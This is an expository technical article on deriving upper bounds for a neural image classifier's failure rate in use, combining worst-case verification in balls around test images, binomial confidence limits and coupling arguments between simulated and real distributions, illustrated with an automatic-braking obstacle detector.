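# Upper bounds on a neural classifier's failure rate from its worst outputs near each test point

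## What is being bounded, and why the test error rate is not enough

A neural classifier is a neural network that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Engineers usually judge a classifier by its test error rate, the share of examples it misclassifies in a set not used for training. When the classifier controls something that can injure people, they need to know how often it will fail in use. The test error rate is a good guide to this only if the test examples are numerous and resemble the inputs met in use. Researchers have therefore looked for upper bounds that the failure rate in use cannot exceed as long as stated assumptions hold. The bound described here is based on a worst-case count, in which a test example counts as a failure if any input within a fixed distance of it would make the classifier fail.

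Suppose a car brakes automatically when a camera-based detector outputs "obstacle". Its makers test the detector on 1,000 images from a driving simulator, each with an obstacle in the car's path, and the detector outputs "no obstacle" on 2 of them. They then connect it to a real camera and want to know how often it will output "no obstacle" on the road when an obstacle is there. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies a system of this kind, an emergency brake in the driving simulator CARLA that relies on the object detector YOLO11.

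### Scores, distances and distributions

A classifier uses a function f that takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns a score for each class. It then outputs the class with the highest score. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) uses this form. For example, a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of d = 10,000 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). If f gives "obstacle" a score of 2.3 and "no obstacle" a score of 0.9, the output is "obstacle". Let c be the bad output, the class whose rate one wants to bound, in this case "no obstacle". The margin at an input is the top score minus the score of c, which is 1.4 here. It is zero wherever c has the top score.

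A norm measures how far apart two images are by turning the list of pixel differences into a single length. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, and the maximum norm is the largest single difference. Brightening all 10,000 pixels by 0.01 produces a Euclidean distance of 1 but a maximum-norm distance of only 0.01, while turning one pixel from black to white produces a distance of 1 in both norms. A radius therefore means little without a stated norm. The ball of radius ξ around a test input z contains every input x whose distance from z is at most ξ. With the maximum norm and ξ = 0.01, it contains every image in which no pixel differs from z by more than 0.01.

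If the scores have Lipschitz constant L, changing the input by some distance changes each score by at most L times that distance. With L = 2, an input change of 0.1 changes each score by at most 0.2. The "obstacle" score of 2.3 then stays at 2.1 or above and the "no obstacle" score of 0.9 stays at 1.1 or below, so the output cannot change. L depends on the norm used to measure distance, and a constant that is valid for the Euclidean norm may not be valid for the maximum norm.

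The remaining ingredients are two probability distributions. The operational distribution P describes the inputs that the classifier meets in use. The test distribution Q describes the source of the n test inputs z_1, ..., z_n. In the example P covers real camera images with an obstacle in the path, Q covers simulated ones, and n is 1,000. The true rate is the probability that the classifier outputs c on an input drawn from P:

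true rate = Pr[classifier outputs c at x], with x drawn from P.

Reliability engineers call P the operational profile. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines the misclassification probability per input in a similar way, by adding up the probabilities of all misclassified inputs in operation.

The same detector can have different failure rates under different distributions. Suppose it misses 0.1% of obstacles by day and 1% at night, and that night scenes make up 10% of the simulated images but 30% of the real ones. Its failure rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19% under the simulated distribution Q and 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 1% = 0.37% under the real distribution P, nearly twice as high.

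### The rate of an output and the rate of errors

The true rate defined above is the rate at which a particular output occurs, which is easy to confuse with the rate of wrong outputs. Measuring an output rate doesn't require labels, which record the correct class of each input. For example, we can run the detector on 1,000 camera images from ordinary driving and count how often it outputs "no obstacle". If it does so 310 times, the output rate is 31%. If the road was clear in 300 of the images, then without labels for the individual images we know only that the detector missed between 10 and 310 obstacles.

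A stable output can also be wrong. Zhao and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that outputs "dogs" for every input. Changing the input never changes its output, but it is wrong about everything that is not a dog.

The same ambiguity also arises for inputs near a test point. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found three incompatible definitions of a harmful change in the literature. Let x be the original input and x′ the changed one. Under the "prediction change" definition, the change is harmful if the classifier's outputs at x and x′ differ. Under "corrupted instance", it is harmful if the output at x′ differs from the correct class of x. Under "error region", it is harmful if the output at x′ differs from the correct class of x′ itself. Only the error-region definition guarantees a real mistake at x′, but it is also the hardest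 to apply because it requires a label for every changed input, and such labels are usually unavailable (*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, 2019).

The definitions agree if the classifier is right at x and small changes never alter the correct class. The second condition is plausible for small balls. Zhao and colleagues rely on earlier measurements of image datasets, in which images of different classes were at least 2r apart, where r is about three to seven times the ball radius commonly used in robustness studies. The condition fails for large balls, because changing enough pixels can erase any obstacle from an image.

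*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) contains a version that needs no labels, which is the probability that the ball around a random input contains some input with a chosen output. This is an output rate computed over balls rather than single inputs, and it is the version to use when counting the bad output c.

In the obstacle example, the output rate equals the error rate because the makers chose only scenes with an obstacle in the path for both P and Q, so every "no obstacle" output is a miss. In the simulator, they know an obstacle is present because they put it there. On the road, that knowledge comes only from the definition of P, and nobody has to label individual camera images. This rate excludes false alarms on clear roads. To bound those, an engineer would take clear roads as the population and "obstacle" as the bad output. Zhao and colleagues make a similar distinction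 for traffic lights. They consider misreading a red light as green a safety problem, and misreading a green light as red a performance problem.

### How a test error rate comes out too low

A classifier can make few or no errors on a test set by chance, even when its true failure rate is higher. If the true rate is p and the test images are independent draws from P, the probability of seeing no failure in n images is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Seeing no failures in 1,000 images therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.3%. With 2 failures, the corresponding limit is about 0.63%, three times the observed 0.2%. Stricter targets require many more tests. Reeb, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation*, estimate that guaranteeing a failure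 rate below one in a million takes at least a million real test runs. For a target of one in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives a figure of about three billion runs, assuming none of them fails.

These calculations require independent images, and successive frames of a video are not independent. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, examined detectors that find cars in laser scans, and treated each whole recording as one independent unit. Neither of two widely used driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, had enough data by that count to show that a detector met any of the target limits. If the 1,000 simulated images came from ten simulated drives, a result without failures might be no stronger evidence than ten independent trials without failures, which exclude only failure rates above 26%.

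More images reduce the role of chance, but not any difference between Q and P. A million simulated images would give a very precise estimate of the failure rate in simulation but leave the rate on the road unknown. The gap between the two can be wide. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *A Synthetic-Driven Vision System for Assembly Step Recognition*, trained a detector of machine parts and tools entirely on synthetic images. It found 98.54% of the objects in synthetic test images and 75.49% in real ones, so the share it missed rose about seventeenfold, from 1.46% to 24.51%. In dim light it found only 65.65%. The parts were shiny metal, whose reflections are hard to render, so the factor of seventeen may be unusually large. But the review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) lists lighting, texture, occlusion and sensor characteristics among the causes of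 the gap, and all of them apply to a camera on a car.

Realistic rendering does not guarantee that results in simulation carry over to the real world. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) compared real road scenes with matching synthetic ones from ten image generators. Neither image similarity nor output agreement reliably indicated that a perception network used the same parts of the scene in both. A correct output on a simulated image can therefore depend on evidence that the real image lacks. In robot navigation, *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) reports 28 disturbances that looked harmless in simulation but sent the physical robot out of bounds.

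Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou (2023), in *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift*, point out that a safety figure can change even when every operational input is of a kind the developers already know, as in the day-and-night calculation. Measuring the rate again in use would update the figure, but it requires labelled operational data, which, they note, developers often cannot collect.

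A statistical guarantee that assumes P and Q are the same offers no protection when they differ. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) describes a predictor of robot failures with a proven limit on its error rate. In one setting, the observed error rate over 30 trials on real hardware was slightly above that limit. With so few trials, chance may be the whole explanation. The paper also names the difference between simulated and real camera images as a possible cause.

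A neural network's output can also flip when its input changes very slightly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image can make a network misclassify it, and that the same change can make another network, trained on different data, misclassify the image too. This matters for the obstacle detector even if nobody attacks it, because a simulated image and a camera image of the same scene differ slightly in almost every pixel. A correct output on one therefore does not guarantee a correct output on the other.

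Developers can train networks to withstand such changes, with partial success. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four image classifiers trained this way. The best of them, Swin-L, classified 79.7% of 1,000 unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 62.3% when an automated attack could shift every pixel by up to 4/255, or 1.6% of the brightness range. This drop probably overstates the effect of a new camera, because an attack searches for the worst change and a camera does not. But ordinary changes also reduce accuracy. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers nine common changes, including JPEG compression and fog, and reports that a blur like that of frosted glass cut one classifier's accuracy by 9.4%.

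### Why a bound should err high

Reeb and colleagues, who work at Bosch, explain why industry often wants at least an upper bound on the true failure probability when an accurate estimate is unavailable. Where safety or the law is at stake, wrongly judging a system reliable is far worse than wrongly judging it unreliable. They derive their upper bound by bounding how much the simulated and real distributions can differ.

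Suppose the makers may sell the detector only if its true rate is below 0.5%. An estimate that is right on average is still often too low. It might be 0.4% for a detector whose true rate is 0.6%, and that detector would then go on the road. A valid upper bound rules this out, but it might be 0.9% for a detector whose true rate is 0.3%, and the makers would then pay for tests or a redesign they did not need.

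Engineers call a figure conservative if it errs on the side of safety. For example, Cleaveland and colleagues call their model of a braking system conservative if the probability of safety computed from it is never higher than that of the real system. Similarly, an upper bound on a failure rate is conservative if it is never lower than the true rate. A bound of 100% always meets this condition, so a useful bound must also be low enough to inform a decision. A bound is conservative only while its assumptions hold. If they fail, it can be too low, just as an estimate can.

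## Counting the worst output in each ball

The worst-case count overestimates failures because it can include test images that the detector got right. It includes such an image if the detector fails on a nearby image that the camera might deliver instead.

### The procedure

Engineers need a trained classifier, n test inputs from Q, a bad output c, a norm and a radius ξ. They also need a verifier, which is a program that tries to prove that no input in a given ball gets output c. For each test input z_i they do the following:

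1. Run the classifier on z_i. If the output is c, flag z_i and go on to the next test input.
2. Otherwise, run the verifier on the ball of radius ξ around z_i. If it proves that no input in the ball gets output c, leave z_i unflagged.
3. If the verifier finds an input in the ball with output c, or stops without an answer, flag z_i.

The number of flagged inputs, K, is the worst-case count, and K/n is the worst-case rate.

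The unanswered cases in step 3 are common. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines a verifier as a program that either proves that the output is the same throughout the ball or returns "unknown". A verifier is complete if it produces a counterexample whenever the output does vary. Complete verification takes too long for large networks, so most current research is on verifiers that leave some balls unresolved. Flagging those balls can make the count too high, but the count is never too low if the verifier is sound, meaning that it never declares a ball free of the bad output when some input in the ball produces it. An automated attack that finds nothing in the ball does not meet this standard, because it may have missed such an input.

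The definition that Brau and colleagues use covers any change of output, whereas the count includes only changes to c. Suppose a detector has the outputs "car", "pedestrian" and "no obstacle", and c is "no obstacle". If the output switches from "car" to "pedestrian" somewhere in the ball, that switch is no reason to flag the image.

A ball contains the bad output exactly when the smallest margin in it is zero (counting ties as bad). A verifier can rule this out by proving that the margin stays above zero throughout the ball, for instance by using a Lipschitz constant.

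### Upper and lower counts

The same balls also give a lower bound. K_high is the number of flagged test inputs, and K_low is the number whose whole ball provably gets output c. An unresolved ball adds one to K_high and nothing to K_low. If each test input is replaced by any point in its own ball, the number of bad outputs lies between K_low and K_high.

A small example shows how the two counts depend on the radius. The inputs are single numbers, the classifier gives the bad output c for inputs of 0.8 or more, and the five test inputs are 0.2, 0.5, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. With radius ξ = 0.1, the ball around 0.75 runs from 0.65 to 0.85, so some of its inputs give c. The ball around 0.95 runs from 0.85 to 1.05, so all of its inputs give c.

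| ξ | K_low | K_high | Range for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 20% to 60% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 4 | 0% to 80% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 5 | 0% to 100% |

At ξ = 0 both counts equal the ordinary count of bad outputs. As ξ grows, each ball contains all the smaller balls around the same point, so K_high can only rise and K_low can only fall. If an imperfect verifier settles a large ball but fails on a smaller one inside it, the engineers can keep the counts consistent with this rule by reusing the large ball's proof, which also covers the smaller one.

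Some methods return, for each test input, a radius r_i within which no input gets output c. K_high is then the number of test inputs with r_i below ξ, and sorting the r_i gives this count for every ξ.

### Allowing for the size of the sample

K/n describes only the n images in the test set, and another 1,000 images from the same simulator would give a somewhat different count. The engineers want an upper limit on q, the probability that a new input from Q lies within distance ξ of an input with output c. If the test inputs are independent, and the classifier and ξ were fixed beforehand, the number of test inputs with a bad output in their ball follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability q.

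The usual limit for such counts is the Clopper-Pearson limit:

U = the largest p for which Pr[Binomial(n, p) ≤ K] ≥ δ.

With δ = 5%, any rate above U would produce a count of K or fewer less than 5% of the time. U therefore falls below q for at most 5% of the test sets the engineers might have drawn. *RubricWorld* (2026), a paper on automatic graders, gives the equivalent formula that software uses, in which U is the (1 − δ) quantile of a beta distribution with parameters K + 1 and n − K, or 1 if K = n. The beta distribution is only a way to calculate U and does not represent a prior belief about q.

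Statisticians call this limit exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself rather than a normal approximation, but its actual confidence is usually somewhat above the stated 95%. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a randomized variant that is less conservative because its confidence is exactly the stated level. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) also bounds the error rates of a perception system, using Clopper-Pearson limits rather than the narrower Wilson intervals because its safety proof requires a guarantee that holds for a finite sample.

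Suppose the makers of the obstacle detector test a new version on 1,000 simulated images. It outputs "no obstacle" on 4 of them, and the procedure flags 31, including those 4. The two counts lead to very different limits:

| | Count | Share of images | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs on the images themselves | 4 | 0.4% | about 0.9% |
| Flagged images | 31 | 3.1% | about 4.2% |

The 0.9% limit allows for chance but applies only to images from the simulator. The 4.2% limit also allows for each image moving by up to ξ. Testing more images would shrink only the part of the 4.2% limit that is due to chance. With 310 of 10,000 images flagged, the limit would be about 3.4%, and further testing would not bring it below 3.1% if the flagged share stayed the same.

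A better verifier might help more. Suppose that, of the 27 images that the detector got right but the procedure flagged, the verifier found a bad output near 12 and gave no answer on 15. If a stronger verifier cleared all 15, the count would fall to 16 and the limit to about 2.4%. The makers may try several verifiers on the same test images without weakening the guarantee. Every sound verifier flags at least the images that have a bad output in their ball, so the limit from any of these counts is at least as high as the limit from the true count.

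The lower count needs a downward correction. If the classifier outputs "no obstacle" throughout the ball for only 1 of the 4 failed images, the 95% lower limit is about 0.005%. For both limits to hold together with 95% confidence, the makers can compute each at 97.5%, which raises the upper limit to about 4.4%.

If the procedure flags nothing, the rule of three again gives an upper limit of about 3/n, which now covers the whole ball around each image. *CC-Cert* (2021) applies the same kind of limit to random changes of a single image, such as rotations, and notes that reaching a bound of one in 10,000 takes at least 10,000 samples. At 95% confidence, it takes about 30,000. Such sampling bounds the share of changes that mislead the classifier, but it cannot show that the ball contains no bad inputs, and even one among billions would be enough to flag it.

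Some ball checks are random and have a small chance of wrongly clearing a ball. One is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives a correction for the resulting count. For example, suppose each check has at most a 0.1% chance of wrongly clearing a ball. Over 1,000 images, there would be at most one wrong clearance on average, and the chance of more than three would be at most about 2%. Raising the count from 31 to 34 allows for three wrong clearances. The limit becomes about 4.5%, with an overall confidence of about 93%.

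### Fixing the radius before counting

The binomial limit assumes that the makers chose ξ without looking at the count. Suppose they need a limit below 2%, which allows at most 12 flagged images out of 1,000. They start with 31 and shrink ξ until only 12 remain. The calculation then gives a limit below 2%, but the 95% confidence no longer applies, because they chose the radius to make the count low enough. Shrinking ξ also defeats the purpose of the ball, which is to cover the difference between simulated and real images, because that difference stays the same.

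Errors of this kind can be hard to spot. In *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) found one in a previously published guarantee for classifiers under attack. The proof treated a number computed from the calibration data as if it had been fixed in advance, and a later paper repeated the mistake. Massena and colleagues correct it by evaluating on separate data. The makers of the detector can do the same by choosing ξ with one set of images and counting with another.

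Massena and colleagues also prove limits that hold for all radii at once, so a user can look at the counts at every radius before choosing one. For an upper limit alone, they replace δ with δ/(n − 1) and add 1/n to the result. With 31 of 1,000 images flagged, this raises the 95% limit from about 4.2% to about 5.9%.

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, use another method to get a guarantee for every radius. They draw random inputs and record the classifier's confidence in each output and the distance from each input to the nearest one with a different output. If the sample is large enough and contains no input with confidence above κ and distance below ρ, such inputs have probability below a chosen ε. This holds for all κ and ρ at once, and the required sample size doesn't depend on the number of pixels or the size of the network.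 However, their formula requires about 6,300 inputs for ε = 1% at 95% confidence, whereas the rule of three requires about 300 for a single radius fixed in advance. If the distances are measured by an attack rather than a sound verifier, the guarantee covers only the failures that the attack can find.

These corrections repair the statistics of choosing among radii. They give no assurance that the chosen radius is large enough for the road.

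### The same count as certified accuracy

Research on robust classifiers already reports a closely related number. Brau and colleagues define certified robust accuracy at a given radius as the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which it provably keeps the same output throughout the ball. Suppose that engineers want to count wrong outputs of every kind, and give each ball the label of the test input at its centre. They then leave a test input unflagged exactly when it adds to the certified accuracy, so

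worst-case rate of wrong outputs = 1 − certified robust accuracy at radius ξ.

In the example, every image contains an obstacle and the detector has two outputs, so "no obstacle" is the only wrong one. The 31 flagged images correspond to a certified accuracy of 96.9%. With more than two outputs, one minus the certified accuracy is at least as high as the worst-case rate for any single wrong output, and it may be much higher because it also counts balls in which the classifier switches to a different wrong output.

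The definition needs both conditions because a stable output can still be wrong. The identity also requires the test point's label to be correct throughout the ball, so it suits only small radii.

### An experiment on conformal prediction

In the closest published experiment, Massena and colleagues apply upper and lower counts to conformal prediction. This method outputs a set of classes instead of a single one, and aims to include the correct class with a chosen probability, such as 90%. To build the sets, a user computes a score for the correct class of each image in a calibration set, with higher scores for worse fits. The user then picks a threshold that most of these scores do not exceed. For 3,000 calibration images and a 90% target, the threshold is the 2,701st smallest score. The set for a new image contains every class whose score does not exceed the threshold. Coverage is the share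 of images whose set contains the correct class.

Altering an image can push the score of the correct class above the threshold, so that the set no longer contains that class. Massena and colleagues therefore bound the highest and lowest score that the correct class can have within a ball around each image. An image counts as covered if the highest score is within the threshold, and as missed if the lowest score exceeds it. This is the flagging procedure with "the set omits the correct class" as the bad event. The lower bound on coverage corresponds to K_high, and the upper bound to K_low.

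The CIFAR-10 experiment, on small photographs in ten classes, used 3,000 images to set the threshold and 5,000 others for the count, and repeated this for 20 random splits. The binomial correction used δ = 10⁻⁴ for all radii and both bounds together, which leaves an error probability of about 10⁻⁸ for each individual limit. If 500 of the 5,000 images might lose their correct class, an ordinary 95% limit for one radius would be about 10.7%. The stricter limit would be about 12.6%, so the guaranteed coverage would be about 87.4%. The theorem in the body of the paper omits the extra 1/n in the appendix proofs, but this is only 0.02 percentage points for 5,000 images.

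The bounds on coverage were less pessimistic for networks designed to have a small Lipschitz constant than for networks checked with CROWN, a general-purpose verifier. Each method ran on a network suited to it, so this comparison reflects the networks as well as the checking methods. In a separate comparison of methods on a single deeper network, CROWN ran out of memory. For the larger image datasets CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, the team computed bounds only for the Lipschitz-designed networks. The ImageNet run used 15,000 images for calibration and 35,000 for evaluation, so the count is practical at that scale when checking each ball takes little compute.

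The paper also tests sets enlarged until the coverage guarantee holds under any change within the ball. On ImageNet, with a Euclidean radius of 0.02 and a coverage target of 90%, the enlarged sets contained 111 of the 1,000 classes on average and covered 97.4% of the test images. Guarding against the worst case in every ball made the sets too large for many uses and raised coverage above the target.

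### Other ways to bound a failure rate

Each part of the procedure has a published source, and several methods are similar to it. But apparently no study has used the flagged count with a radius ξ to bound how often a deployed classifier gives one chosen output.

Cleaveland and colleagues divide the possible states of their braking system, such as its distance from the obstacle, into cells. For each cell they compute a binomial confidence interval for the probability of detection. They then widen the interval to allow for changes in that probability within the cell. Like the worst-case count, this method allows for both chance and nearby conditions. But here the nearby conditions are states of the car, and the method needs no verifier to examine the images around each test image.

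Günther and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers*, assume that the scores for one class follow a normal distribution, estimate its mean and spread, and use these to calculate how often a score falls on the wrong side of the threshold. In a simulation with 200 test points per class, the classifier got 3% of one class wrong, and their estimated upper bound was 7.3%. Like the flagged count, this method can use information from correct outputs that were nearly wrong. But it fails if the scores are not normally distributed, and in their breast cancer example only one of the two classes passed the normality test. It also does not account for a difference between P and Q.

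Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, argue that a region around a data point where the classifier is provably right justifies a smaller upper bound on the error rate than the test results alone would. They assume that P and Q are the same, and they must know the region's probability and choose the region independently of the test sample. In the worst-case count, by contrast, a proof about a ball only prevents an increase. Any test image whose ball has not been proved free of failures adds a failure to the count, even if the detector never made one.

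## When the count bounds the true rate

The 4.2% limit on the obstacle detector's failure rate applies to simulated images and anything within ξ of them. It also applies to camera images from the road if some pairing matches each one with a simulated image at most ξ away and uses each kind of image exactly as often as it occurs. Mathematicians call such a pairing a coupling.

### Pairing operational inputs with test inputs

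A coupling of P and Q is a rule for drawing a pair of inputs, X and Z, such that X on its own follows P and Z on its own follows Q. For the detector, X is a camera image and Z is a simulated one. The makers could pick a traffic scene at random, photograph it to get X and render it to get Z. This is a coupling if the photographs follow P and the renderings follow Q.

The same two distributions have many couplings, and the distances within pairs can differ greatly from one coupling to another. If P and Q are identical, drawing X and Z independently produces pairs that are usually far apart, while setting Z = X produces pairs at distance zero. The bound requires only that some coupling with close pairs exists, and the makers don't have to know what it is.

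Let B be the bad region, which is the set of all inputs with output c, and let B_ξ be the set of all inputs within ξ of some point in B. The true rate is P(B), the probability of B under P. The probability q that the flagged count estimates is Q(B_ξ). The central result is:

If some coupling of P and Q keeps X and Z within ξ of each other with probability one, then P(B) ≤ Q(B_ξ).

To prove it, suppose that X lies in B. Since Z is at most ξ away from X, it is within ξ of a bad input and therefore lies in B_ξ. So whenever X is in B, Z is in B_ξ, and the first event cannot be more probable than the second:

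P(B) = Pr[X in B] ≤ Pr[Z in B_ξ] = Q(B_ξ).

The two equalities hold because X follows P and Z follows Q. The proof makes no assumptions about the network, the number of pixels or the shape of the bad region.

The same argument, applied to the inputs outside B, shows that the true rate is at least the probability, under Q, that the whole ball around an input gets output c. The upper and lower limits computed earlier for the detector are therefore also limits on its failure rate on the road. The test images still have to be independent draws from Q. The camera images may depend on one another, as successive video frames do, because the true rate is a probability for a single input.

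### Why no lower bound is possible from the same information

The makers cannot improve on the inequality in the proof if all they know about P is that a close coupling exists, even though a camera image whose partner lies in B_ξ need not be bad itself. To see why, let Z be drawn from Q. If Z lies in B_ξ, let X* be a bad input at most ξ from Z. Otherwise, let X* = Z. Let P* be the distribution of X*. X* is always at most ξ from Z, so P* satisfies the condition of the theorem. X* is bad exactly when Z lies in B_ξ, so P*(B) = Q(B_ξ). Any smaller upper bound would be wrong if P* were the operational distribution.

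To illustrate the construction, suppose each of the five test inputs in the earlier example has probability 20% under Q, and ξ is again 0.1. Moving 0.75 to 0.8, where the bad outputs begin, makes three of the five inputs bad, so the upper bound is 60%. Moving 0.85 to 0.76 instead leaves only 0.95 in the bad region, so the lower bound is 20%.

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) prove a more general version of this result in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They use the infinity-Wasserstein distance between two distributions, written W∞, which is the smallest r for which some coupling pairs inputs at most r apart with probability one. The W∞ ball of radius ξ around Q contains every distribution within ξ of Q. They show that, for a loss measuring how bad each input is, the highest expected loss over this ball equals the expected value, under Q, of the worst loss within ξ of each input.

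Now let the loss be 1 for inputs in B and 0 for all others. The expected loss is then the probability of a bad output, and the worst loss near a test input is 1 exactly when that input lies in B_ξ. The theorem becomes

largest P(B) over all P with W∞(P, Q) ≤ ξ = Q(B_ξ).

The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is closed and bounded, which is true of images whose pixels lie between 0 and 1. It also assumes that the bad region includes its boundary. This holds if the scores are continuous and ties count as bad. Kuhn and colleagues point out that adversarial training also uses the worst loss within a ball when it fits a network to altered examples. A developer who trains a network this way is therefore already trying to reduce a quantity closely related to the bound.

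### Strassen's theorem

The coupling condition is also the weakest one that makes the bound hold for every possible bad region. This follows from Volker Strassen's 1965 theorem. In the form needed here, a coupling that pairs all inputs within ξ exists if and only if P(B) ≤ Q(B_ξ) for every set B that has a well-defined probability. The theorem above covers the easier direction, that such a coupling implies the inequality. Strassen's theorem adds that if no such coupling exists, the inequality fails for some set B.

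An example with three equally likely camera images and three equally likely simulated ones shows why. Suppose two of the camera images have only one simulated image within ξ, and it is the same one for both. It can be paired with only one of them, so no complete pairing exists. A detector that fails on exactly those two camera images has a true failure rate of two thirds, but the procedure flags only one of the three simulated images.

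*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) cites a proof that some coupling always reaches the smallest radius in the definition of W∞, so that radius is never just a limit that couplings approach. The condition of the theorem is therefore equivalent to W∞(P, Q) ≤ ξ. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) extend Strassen's theorem to classes that occur with different frequencies, and use the extension to connect a classifier's error under attack to W∞ balls around the distribution of each class.

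The bound can hold for a particular detector without any close coupling. If the detector never outputs "no obstacle", its true rate is zero whatever the camera delivers. But the makers could not rely on this without already knowing P(B), which is what they want to find out. A coupling lets them justify the bound from the simulator and the camera alone, so the same ξ remains valid when they retrain the detector, and they only have to redo the count.

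### When some inputs have no partner

W∞ depends only on the largest distance that the coupling cannot avoid, however rarely it occurs. If one camera image in a million is taken through a muddy lens and the simulator never renders mud, ξ must be at least the distance from that image to the nearest simulated one. The procedure would then flag nearly every test point.

It is usually better to leave such inputs unpaired. Suppose that a coupling keeps X and Z within ξ of each other except with probability η. When X is bad, either Z lies in B_ξ or the pair is too far apart. Adding the two probabilities gives

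P(B) ≤ Q(B_ξ) + η.

If 0.5% of camera images have no simulated partner within ξ, the upper limit on the detector's failure rate rises from 4.2% to 4.7%. The lower limit falls by the same amount, to zero. With a larger ξ, more inputs have partners but more test images are flagged, so the makers can look for the radius that gives the lowest upper limit. They must choose it before counting the flagged images, or use limits that hold for all radii at once.

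The size of η matters most for strict targets. If the makers need a failure rate below 0.5% and η is 0.5%, the bound is too high even if no test image is flagged. For a target of one in a million, they would have to show that fewer than one operational input in a million lacks a partner.

Kuhn and colleagues show that the smallest possible η at a given radius is the largest value of P(B) − Q(B_ξ) over all sets B. The best coupling therefore leaves unpaired exactly the share that must be added to make the bound hold for every bad region.

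They also solve the worst-case problem for distributions that satisfy the relaxed condition. They state it with the Lévy-Prokhorov distance, which uses a single number for both the radius and the unpaired share, but changing the unit of distance allows any combination of ξ and η. For a loss of 0 or 1, their formula reduces to Q(B_ξ) + η, capped at 100%. Moving every flagged input to a bad neighbour, and a further share η of the inputs to the bad region from any distance, gives the worst distribution. The relaxed bound is therefore also the best possible, unless the classifier has no bad inputs.

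### Test data from the operational distribution need no ball

Suppose the makers test the detector on 1,000 independent camera images drawn from P itself. P and Q are then the same, so the coupling Z = X has distance zero and the theorem holds with ξ = 0. The makers don't need balls to account for failures on images outside the sample, because the binomial correction already allows for them. If the detector fails on 4 of the 1,000, its true rate is at most about 0.9% at 95% confidence. Drawing balls and flagging 31 images would raise the limit to 4.2%, which is needlessly pessimistic.

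This remains true for a network whose output flips under tiny changes. Even if a bad input lies close to every camera image, the true rate is low when the camera almost never produces one. If the camera often produces such inputs, they appear in the sample at the same rate. This could fail if an attacker chose the inputs, but only because they would then no longer follow P.

The coupling pairs each operational input with a possible draw from Q, which usually isn't one of the n images in the test set. The worry about images in between mistakenly assumes that the coupling pairs inputs with the test images themselves. Requiring a test image within ξ of every operational input would be hopeless for images, even if P and Q were identical.

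Measurements on CIFAR-10, whose 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs come from the same collection, show how far apart such images are. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, found that for about 82% of the test images, the nearest training image in the maximum norm belonged to a different class. (Their table labels this figure as accuracy, but their text calls it a high error rate, and the corresponding 95% for a dataset with 100 classes makes sense only as an error rate.) Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that no test image was closer than 0.220 to a training image of another class. Together, these results imply that at least 82% of the test images were 0.220 or more away from every training image, which is about seven times the radius commonly used in robustness studies of this dataset.

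### Covering the input space is not enough

The bound can fail even when every operational input has a test input nearby, because the test inputs may not reflect how often operational inputs occur in each region. Let the inputs be numbers between 0 and 1, and place ten test inputs at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. With ξ = 0.05, every possible input lies within ξ of a test input. Suppose the classifier gives the bad output from 0.91 upwards. Only the ball around 0.95 includes inputs in that region, so the worst-case rate is 10%. But if half of all operational inputs lie above 0.91, the true rate is 50%.

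The theorem does not apply here because no close coupling exists. Q gives the test input 0.95 a probability of 10%, so it can be the partner of only 10% of the operational inputs. Half of the operational inputs need it as a partner, so 40% are left without one. If the other half are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, they all have partners, so η is 40%. The relaxed bound is then 10% + 40% = 50%, which equals the true rate.

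Neither a larger test set with the same proportions nor a finer grid would help. With 1,000 evenly spaced test inputs and a suitably smaller ξ, the worst-case rate would still be about 10%.

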